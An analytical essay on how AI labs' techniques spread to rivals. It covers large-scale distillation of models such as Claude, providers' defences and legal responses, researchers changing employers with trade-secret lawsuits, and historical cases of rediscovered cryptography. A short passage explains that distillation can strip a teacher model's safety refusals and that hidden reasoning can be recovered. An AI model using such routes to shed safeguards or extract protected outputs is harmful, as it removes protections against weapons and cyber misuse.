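The labs seem to have collected enough data to matter. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together got 150 to 400 billion, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3, which Lambert helped develop, was trained on about 20 billion tokens in the stage where a model learns from written examples. Lambert wrote that the Chinese labs' data could "meaningfully improve" their post-training.

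Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to affect its V4 model. By the same assumption, they would come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, close to what the Qwen students needed. But those students were small and learned from R1's complete chains of thought, so this little data from Claude probably didn't do much for a model the size of V4.

Collecting the text is also not enough. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers make a student worse, for reasons they can't predict. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Developers of open reasoning models have had trouble replacing older teachers with newer, stronger ones, and sometimes a surprisingly small model works best. The hardest part is often finding good prompts, which the developer has to supply.

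Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because another model's answers can't replace the student model's own attempts, which take up most of the computing. Distilled text is most useful before this stage, when it can give the model a reasonable approach to problems in a field where it is weak. Lambert gives the example of a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese lab could train on a first set of answers from one of them, but would then need months of its own work.

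A student model can outperform its teacher. According to Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, partly because the company had distilled unfinished versions of Opus so well. Chinese labs might occasionally manage something similar, though with much less access to the teacher.

Interconnected, a newsletter whose author had just visited most of China's leading labs, argued that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are short of good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write training examples. By this argument, labs inside large companies such as Alibaba have less reason to copy because they can use data from the company's other businesses. Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the largest campaign of all. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba sought Claude's data even though it had plenty of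 its own.

Distillation also lets a lab without enough chips rent someone else's. Lambert thinks this explains much of the Chinese labs' interest in it, since accessing a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

### Copying without the safeguards

An inventor worried about safety may care more about the safeguards a student model lacks than about the computing its developer saved. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop its teacher from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The student's developer chooses the prompts and can leave every refusal out of the training data. The student may then have some of the teacher's skill without its safeguards, although the developer could train in its own.

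If the developer also releases the weights, other labs can distil that model in turn without contacting an American company. Lambert suspects that open models may even be easier to learn from. An American provider that blocked every false account would still have no control over this second round of copying.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers have several defences, but none is complete. The most common is to hide a model's chain of thought and show customers a summary, as OpenAI did with o1. Lambert thinks that answers would be very hard to learn from without the full chain, and that this is why Google stopped showing Gemini's chains.

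According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to get around the restriction. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov also recovered or approximated hidden reasoning well enough to train other models on it (*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, 2026). Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder and more expensive, but it also hurts honest users. Some early academic research on reasoning models had relied on Gemini's visible chains, and outsiders can no longer check how a model reached an answer.

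### Banning accounts

Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts on a narrow subject, sent from accounts that seem to act together. A single prompt asking Claude to analyse data like an expert is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are probably part of a distillation campaign. The three agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

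Banned accounts come back under other names, often within hours. The companies that sell these accounts also spread requests over several cloud platforms, so no provider sees the whole campaign. Martindale, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), points out that a lab can also buy conversations that other people have already had with a model. This is an even harder problem, because the provider sees only ordinary customers and has nobody suspicious to ban.

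Stricter checks also affect legitimate users. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because false accounts were easiest to set up in these categories. Toner warned the Senate that measures against distillation would probably flag some legitimate customers and could make American companies less competitive.

### Altering the answers

The agencies also recommend that a company subtly change its model's answers when it suspects distillation, to make them less useful for training. Anthropic is developing such safeguards and says they should not make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

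Altered answers could spoil months of a distiller's work if the distiller never noticed them, whereas a ban makes it immediately obvious that a new account is needed. But the agencies themselves report that Chinese labs test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. A lab could also give worse answers to a legitimate customer by mistake, and that customer, who would complain about a ban, may rely on the answers instead.

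### Sharing intelligence

Because the campaigns are spread over many companies, those companies could find them sooner by sharing information. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and Google, about the campaign it stopped in July.

American antitrust law has held back information sharing between the companies, because it restricts what competitors may tell each other and they are unsure how far they can go. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the law would probably allow narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts, but cautious company lawyers will limit them until the government issues a statement confirming they are legal. US authorities issued such a statement for cybersecurity in 2014, and the author's organisation has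 asked for one on distillation.

### Restricting release

A lab can stop outsiders from collecting a model's answers only by denying them access to the model. It can keep its best model for internal use or offer it to a few trusted customers. Epoch AI thinks such restrictions would make it hard for labs with less computing power to keep up by distillation.

Giving up the API is also the most expensive defence. Lambert calls an API a fundamental product that no leading lab will soon risk giving up, especially when cheap Chinese models are competing for the same customers. Interconnected doubts that losing access would hold Chinese labs back for long. It expects a temporary setback while China builds an industry to supply training data, which it considers far easier than making advanced chips.

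### The legal position

The companies' simplest legal complaint is breach of contract. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all concluded that the labs broke their terms of service. These terms are several years old, and American academics and small developers used to worry about them, but according to Lambert no provider took action against any of the smaller developers.

It is less clear whether distillation breaks any other law. Trade-secret law covers information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but a provider sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. Just Security calls it a novel question whether answers collected on a huge scale can be a trade secret. Toner thought a lab that used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might be acquiring a secret by improper means. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against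 hacking, may fit better, because the labs used false credentials to get past access restrictions. But an American court would have great difficulty enforcing a criminal charge against someone in China.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced in the House on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, and would require it to publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze each company's assets.

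The bill had still not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Hansen also called for the government to add the accused labs to the Entity List, which the Commerce Department can do without a new law.

Sanctions would affect American businesses too. Cloud companies would have to check their customers more carefully, and firms that built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. The Entity List may also do little to stop distillation, because it restricts what American companies export to a lab, not what the lab buys through a reseller. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The three agencies allege that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

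## Researchers who change employers

A lab that wants a rival's method can also hire somebody who helped develop it. A recruit can explain why the method works, which a lab can't learn from distilled answers. Toner told the Senate that secrets about designing and training models frequently move between companies, and between countries, in the heads of researchers who change jobs. An employer can sue a researcher who takes files but has much less power over what the researcher remembers, especially in California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters.

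### Meta's recruits in 2025

In June 2025 Meta was behind its competitors in language models, and it set up a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its head, Alexandr Wang, came from the data company Scale AI. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million, as Wang, Feng and Sun note in *AI Spillover is Different* (2025). In a memo to staff on 30 June, which the press published, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 recruits and described their earlier work. Seven had come from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Five of them show how much recruits' knowledge can overlap with what is already public:

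| Researcher | Previous lab | Earlier work | What outsiders knew by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | DeepSeek's R1 method, which gave similar results |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, machine-generated training data | Test scores, but little about the training |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation | Competing guesses based on its pictures |
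| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Gopher and Chinchilla, later Gemini | Full papers on the first two, much less on Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Running models efficiently | Free programs such as vLLM, but not Anthropic's own system |

Chang presumably knows whether GPT-4o generates images by diffusion, which outsiders could not determine from the images alone. Bansal's main subject was less secret, but Bansal could still have known which variations OpenAI had tried and dropped.

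There is no public evidence that any of these people passed on a former employer's secrets. Meta later built its Muse models, but it has not said which of their methods came from recruits. Outsiders therefore can't tell which methods the recruits remembered from earlier jobs, which they invented at Meta, and which they read about in public papers.

Hiring well-known researchers also doesn't guarantee that a company can use what they know. Wang and colleagues make this point about Meta, which cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025. Several of the expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Anyone who leaves after a few months also knows something about Meta's methods, so a wave of hiring can pass techniques to a company's rivals as well as to the company itself.

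### From Thinking Machines back to OpenAI

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several former colleagues. In January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Zoph had led OpenAI's post-training work until 2024.

Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's work on safety systems, left Thinking Machines later in 2026. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones.

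These returns probably brought OpenAI fewer new techniques than Meta got from its recruits. Thinking Machines was less than a year old when the first three left, and its main product was a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. OpenAI mostly regained people who already knew its systems. More know-how probably moved the other way, when the founders took their experience of training OpenAI's models to a new company.

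OpenAI had lost an earlier group in the same way. Several people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, including Tom Brown and Ben Mann, left and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic had the first version of Claude the following year. The founders' experience with GPT-3 must have helped, but the paper was public by then and DeepMind had matched GPT-3 without hiring them. Several of them gave concern about safety as one reason for leaving. If a lab trains its staff to take risks seriously, they may therefore leave too and take its methods with them.

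Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one month of 2026, according to Axios. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, went to Anthropic.

### What a person knows that a paper leaves out

An AI lab can learn from a recruit who recognises the problem in a failing run, just as laser builders learned from people who had a working laser. Recruits can also bring two things that are easier to put into words but that labs seldom publish.

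Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of which experiments failed. Suppose Lab B sees four plausible ways to train a reasoning model, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. If its researchers test them in random order, they need 2.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a recruit from Lab A knows that two of the four failed there, the average falls to 1.5 months. The recruit doesn't have to describe Lab A's successful method, and may only have to say that an idea doesn't seem promising.

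The knowledge researchers bring from a former employer can also be misleading. Someone who had left DeepSeek after reinforcement learning failed on its smaller models might have told a new employer that small models couldn't learn to reason this way. But the TinyZero group later got reinforcement learning to work on number puzzles with an even smaller model.

Researchers who change employers also bring confidence that a direction works. Someone who has seen a method succeed elsewhere has good reason to argue for persisting when the first attempts fail. Rivals got this confidence from the release of OpenAI's o1, but a recruit from OpenAI could have given it to them months earlier, while the model was still private.

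One person rarely knows a whole system, though. Axios notes that research programmes depend on teams that have worked together for a long time. The engineer who designed Lab A's reward may know little about how its data team chose the questions, so Lab B might need several recruits to rebuild the method.

### Measuring what moves with workers

In a 2003 study of learning by hiring, Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu followed engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. They counted how often the new employer's later patents cited the old employer's patents. Hiring helped most when the engineer was an expert in something the new employer didn't already know well. This method would miss most of what moves between AI labs, because they usually keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them.

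Wang and colleagues used job records and company accounts instead. They took over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and traced the movement of AI workers among more than 16,000 American companies. They then estimated a production function, a formula that relates a company's output to what it puts in. In simplified form it is

log Y = a log K + b log L + c log A + d log P

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is ordinary labour and A is the company's own investment in AI. P is the AI investment of the companies it hires AI workers from. If d is above zero, companies gain from the AI investment of their recruits' former employers. If d were 0.01, for example, a company whose P was 10% larger would produce about 0.1% more with the same capital, labour and AI investment of its own.

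They found a gain two to three times as large as the equivalent for ordinary information technology, after adjusting for the number of workers. For comparison, they cite earlier research by Tambe and Hitt, which put the gain to firms hiring IT workers at 20% to 30% of the original employer's return on its own investment.

A successful company can afford to hire from the best employers, so a simple correlation might mean that success leads to such hiring rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues tried to account for this by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, and the result held up. These rules affect how easily workers can leave their old employers but should have little direct effect on the hiring company's productivity.

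Nearly all the benefit came from recruits whose previous employers had few layers of management and ran many quick experiments. Workers at such companies seemed to become generalists who could apply their knowledge elsewhere. Many leading AI labs also work this way, so their staff may be unusually useful to rivals. But most of the 16,000 companies in the study use AI in some other line of business, and the records end in 2023. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much a leading lab gains from one recruit, though it is good evidence that knowledge moves with AI workers.

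AI workers are also concentrating in fewer firms. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* traces their moves within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2022 the top tenth of firms hired 73% of the AI workers who changed employers, compared with 56% in 2010. But in the United States, about 27% of the firms at the centre of the network of AI job moves lost that position in a typical year, compared with about 10% for other kinds of work.

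The study also found that firms at the centre of these flows had higher market values the next year. An increase of one standard deviation in how central a firm was went with a value about 2.3% higher, even after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. The knowledge that recruits bring could explain this, but so could researchers and investors favouring the same promising companies.

### What California law allows

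A California lab can't use a non-compete agreement to stop the researcher who designed its reward method from joining another lab in the state. In such an agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor. California has refused to enforce these agreements against ordinary employees since 1872, and since 2024 its law has expressly applied this rule to agreements signed in other states.

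Lab A can still use trade-secret law to protect particular information. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, it has to show that the information was secret and valuable, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that someone acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. The reward code would probably qualify. The researcher's general skill at designing rewards would not, and neither would anything that other experts already know or can easily find out. What the researcher remembers about the method could be a trade secret too, but proving that someone passed on remembered information is much harder than proving that they passed on a file.

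In some other states, Lab A could argue that the new job is so similar to the old one that the researcher will inevitably use Lab A's secrets. California courts reject this argument because it would in effect create a non-compete agreement, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. They also hold that possessing a secret is not enough to make someone liable. To win against Lab B, Lab A would have to show that Lab B itself acquired or used the secret, or encouraged the researcher to take it.

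Proving that a new employer used stolen information is especially difficult in AI. When a salesperson takes a customer list, the old employer can see who starts calling its customers. An AI lab can't see another lab's training code, and Beck Reed Riden doubts that the lab could trace a specific ability of a finished model to a specific stolen file, even with good evidence of the theft.

Courts sometimes infer from a company's fast progress that it used a rival's technology. In 2019 a California court granted a preliminary injunction to WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former chief executive had started a competitor. Such an order applies until the case is decided. The competitor had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a second employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in that time. The competitor had also put its radar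 at the front of the car's roof, an unusual position that matched WeRide's code.

The same argument would be weaker for AI labs, because several of them usually work on similar ideas at once. DeepSeek showed its first reasoning model about ten weeks after o1-preview, probably because it was already working on it before o1-preview came out.

### xAI's two lawsuits

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's xAI in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. According to PPC Land's summary of xAI's complaint, Li worked across all of the company's technology and copied confidential data to personal storage on 25 July 2025. Li resigned three days later to join OpenAI, after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that xAI also alleged Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

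xAI sued Li on 28 August. Five days later, a judge issued a temporary order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of all its information in Li's possession. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to Li's court filings. Both the lawsuit and the FBI investigation were still open in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

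In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at about the same time, and xAI accused some of them of taking source code and other confidential information. OpenAI replied that xAI hadn't claimed that OpenAI had received these secrets. Its lawyers argued that xAI was relying on the idea of inevitable disclosure, which California doesn't recognise.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). xAI's quick success against Li had made the second case harder, because Li never started work at OpenAI and xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used Li's knowledge.

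xAI's next version concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted the secrets of Grok 4, the model xAI had released that July. Lin found that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that this didn't show OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the case for good, writing that it would be "futile" to continue, as Reuters reported in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

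Lin did not decide whether Li's presentation contained secrets. Under her ruling, a lab does not become liable just by asking applicants what they have worked on. An applicant who describes a method in an interview may still break a confidentiality agreement, but a rival can learn the method this way even if it never hires the applicant. Apple has brought a related complaint against OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios.

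### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding's case was easier for prosecutors because he copied documents. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded hundreds of confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided Google's monitoring software by pasting the material into a notes program and saving it as PDF files.

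While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later. Police arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the first uploads.

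A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

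Each of those convictions carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 for losses, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus.

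Prosecutors presented evidence that Zhisuan planned to copy Google's computing platform, but even with the files, it would have needed suitable chips and engineers who could build a working system. The case shows that courts will punish someone who takes documents, though Google's controls failed to stop the copying for about a year. Prosecutors would have had much less evidence against an engineer who had memorised the most useful ideas.

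### Publishing and careers

A lab that forbids publication to protect its methods may find it harder to hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied the careers of 150,000 computer science researchers. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

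Good researchers both publish more and get better jobs, so it is hard to tell how much a paper itself helps someone get hired. Comparing researchers of similar ability who got different decisions from a conference, partly by luck, makes the effect of an accepted paper easier to see. Employers apparently use acceptance as evidence of ability, which they can't easily judge from outside.

A doctoral student who joins a secretive lab gives up the chance to add to this evidence, so the lab may have to offer higher pay. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that offers that allowed them to publish tended to pay less. A six-month embargo such as DeepMind's harms a researcher less than a ban, because the paper can still appear, though perhaps after a competitor's.

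Secrecy may also help a lab keep its staff, because recruiters at other labs have less reason to notice a junior researcher whose best work is unpublished. This is an inference from the conference study, which did not test a ban on publishing. The effect is probably weaker for senior people, whom rivals know through former colleagues and the products they built. In his memo, Zuckerberg introduced most of Meta's recruits by naming models they had worked on, many of which had no detailed paper.

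Miserocchi and colleagues also found that researchers published less after moving to top firms, which use public papers to choose whom to hire. They estimate that this reduces the number of papers published each year by about 1,000 in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

### Pay, loyalty and access

High pay encourages people to stay, but it is an expensive way to protect a technique. If 20 people understand a method, their employer has to keep all of them, while a rival needs to hire only one or two. Matching a $200 million offer for all 20 would cost $4 billion. An employer can also make leaving costly by granting shares that vest over several years, but a rich competitor can compensate staff for the shares they forfeit.

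Researchers who spoke to Axios also mentioned wanting things besides money, including computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Loyalty to a mission may help a lab keep its staff, and Amodei has reportedly worried that some new recruits come to Anthropic mainly for the money. But people who care about a lab's mission may also leave if they think the lab has abandoned it. A lab that restrains its research for safety reasons could lose ambitious staff to one that doesn't.

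Need-to-know rules limit how much knowledge any one researcher can take to another lab. If the findings of Wang and colleagues apply to leading labs, narrow specialists would also be less useful to a new employer than generalists. Their narrowness would probably make them less useful to their current lab too.

Controls on files help mainly after something has gone wrong. xAI says it restricted access to its model code, monitored unusual downloads and made departing employees certify that they had returned or deleted everything. It alleges that Li signed such a certificate and violated it almost immediately. The company was still able to go to court about a month after the alleged copying. It would have had little evidence to show a judge if Li had only remembered the methods.

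### Paid leave in Britain

British employers can keep a departing employee at home on full pay during the notice period, an arrangement called garden leave. Courts may also enforce a non-compete agreement for a limited time after the notice period ends, if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using non-competes of six months for some British staff and up to a year for senior researchers, who continued to receive pay.

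Such delays are long compared with the time an AI lab stays ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's rivals released their first reasoning models between ten weeks and about six months after o1-preview. On the trend RAND reported, achieving the same result takes about 40% less computing power after six months and about 65% less after a year. A researcher who spends a year at home will therefore return with some knowledge that rivals have already matched or overtaken. Experience of running large projects and recognising failures probably stays useful for longer.

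Non-competes reduce movement but don't come close to ending it. In 1985 Michigan made the agreements enforceable, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in states that still didn't enforce them. Moves between employers fell by about 8% in relative terms, and by more among specialists in narrow fields. In 2015 Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that workers there changed jobs 11% more often afterwards and that pay for new hires rose by 4%.

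These studies measured job moves but not whether workers took secrets with them. They also covered many ordinary employers, few of which would pay a researcher not to work for a year. DeepMind's rule is probably more effective at delaying a particular person, because a rival can't have the recruit working full-time until the period ends. DeepMind has to pay a salary for no work, and some researchers may refuse a job with such a condition.

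The rule also covers only some of the company's staff. DeepMind developed Gemini with staff in both Britain and California, and those in California can join a competitor without waiting.

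## Secret cryptography that outsiders rediscovered

Even if a lab loses no files or staff, another group may find its technique independently. It is hard to tell how long this takes in AI, because labs rarely say when they first had a method. The records are better in cryptography, where intelligence agencies and a computer company kept some of the main ideas secret, academics later published the same ideas, and the people who had kept the secrets eventually revealed when the ideas dated from.

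### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver of a coded message needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely beforehand. Delivering keys was expensive for an army with thousands of radios and impractical for strangers on a computer network.

James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, wondered whether secret keys had to be delivered. Schneier (1998) recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis took his inspiration from a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone, who had suggested that the receiver of a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it, so the caller needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a paper arguing that written messages could in principle be protected the same way, but he had no practical method.

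A practical method needs a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. GCHQ went more than three years without one. Then Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, heard about the problem and solved it in about half an hour, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). Cocks had studied number theory and knew that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard.

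His system, which he wrote up in November 1973, was a version of what people now call RSA. With tiny numbers, it works like this:

1. The receiver picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, with the number 3 as the public key.
2. To send the message 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31.
3. The receiver calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message.

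The 7 is the private key. The receiver chose it because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7, but nobody knows a practical way to split a well-chosen 600-digit product of two primes.

In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Suppose Ann and Ben start with two public numbers, 2 and 11. Ann secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Ben secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. Ann then calculates 5³ and Ben calculates 8⁴. When they divide by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees 2, 11, 8 and 5 but can't find the key if the numbers are large enough.

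Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford, published the general idea and this second method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA in 1977. GCHQ said nothing about its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The claim that GCHQ had discovered public key cryptography rested on the agency's own papers, and the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned it. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* describes the agency's later release of two of Ellis's papers from 1970. The discoveries seem to have been independent. The US Department of Defense's profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* states that Diffie and Hellman did not know about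 the British work at the time.

### The attack that IBM knew about

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, it mixes part of the message with part of the key using XOR, an operation that compares two bits (zeros or ones) and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It then looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four.

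Differential cryptanalysis attacks such a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with a chosen difference. For example, the messages 1010 and 0110 differ by 1100. XOR with the key 0011 turns them into 1001 and 0101, which still differ by 1100. Any other key would give the same difference, so the attacker knows the difference entering the S-box without knowing the key.

The S-box then changes the difference, and some output differences are more common than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives the example of the input difference 110100 in the first S-box. Of the 32 pairs of inputs with that difference, 8 produce the output difference 0010, so an attacker who predicts 0010 is right a quarter of the time. If the attacker finds a pattern of differences that holds through nearly all the rounds often enough, they can use the pairs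 that fit it to work out parts of the key.

IBM's DES design team, which included Don Coppersmith, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They chose S-boxes in which at most 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given nonzero difference produce the same output difference. They also arranged the connections so that a difference would reach at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, or about 26 over 16 rounds. If each S-box independently produces the required output difference with a probability of at most 1 in 4, the whole pattern has a probability of at most about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion (4²⁶).

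After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. A private company kept this secret even though a fairly large team had worked on the cipher. Coppersmith names ten developers at two IBM sites and mentions consultants without naming them.

### What the design gave away

Outsiders could study the S-boxes because IBM had published them in full. Some worked out several of the design rules from the tables alone, and could tell that the designers had chosen the tables for a purpose. The unexplained rules made the cipher stronger, but many outsiders suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

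Eli Biham and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel began work on the attack in 1988. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how they could break a version of DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could break versions with up to 15 of the real cipher's 16 rounds faster than by trying every key. They also found that changing a single entry in one S-box could make DES easier to break. Designers who didn't know about the attack would have been very unlikely to choose S-boxes that resisted it so well.

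Biham and Shamir later found a theoretical attack on the full 16 rounds, but it required the machine under attack to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Then, shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to the publisher, Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had known about the method.

### Why one secret lasted longer

| Idea | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
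|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption in principle | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3 to 4 years |
| Key agreement in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

GCHQ's lead in usable methods averaged about three years. IBM's lead was about five times as long, and the NSA's may have been even longer if it knew the attack before IBM did.

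GCHQ soon lost its lead even though few academics worked on cryptography in the mid-1970s. Those few had a strong motive, because computer networks were spreading and it was easy to see that strangers would need a way to agree on keys. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had worked out a weaker public-key scheme in 1974 without knowing about Diffie and Hellman's work. Cocks found his solution in half an hour, which also suggests that it was easy to find for someone who knew the right mathematics and had heard the question.

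Outside researchers had less reason to think of differential cryptanalysis. They most wanted to break DES, which IBM had strengthened against this attack, so an early version of the idea would have given disappointing results. They needed a weaker cipher to practise on, and in the late 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT supplied one, called FEAL. Bert den Boer used differences between messages to attack it in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, using it against a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir say FEAL prompted the first version of their own attack. Nobody outside seems to have found the idea for 14 years, and then at least three groups reached it or came close within about two years.

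Hints in products made less difference than expected. GCHQ released no product that used public-key encryption, yet outsiders quickly rediscovered it. IBM published a cipher, DES, that was full of hints about differential cryptanalysis, but the technique stayed secret for 16 years. A hint helps most when it shows people what they could achieve. Outsiders could learn from the DES S-boxes only that IBM and the NSA were hiding something, whereas OpenAI's o1 showed rivals what a reasoning model could do. The secret behind o1 held fairly well until its release.

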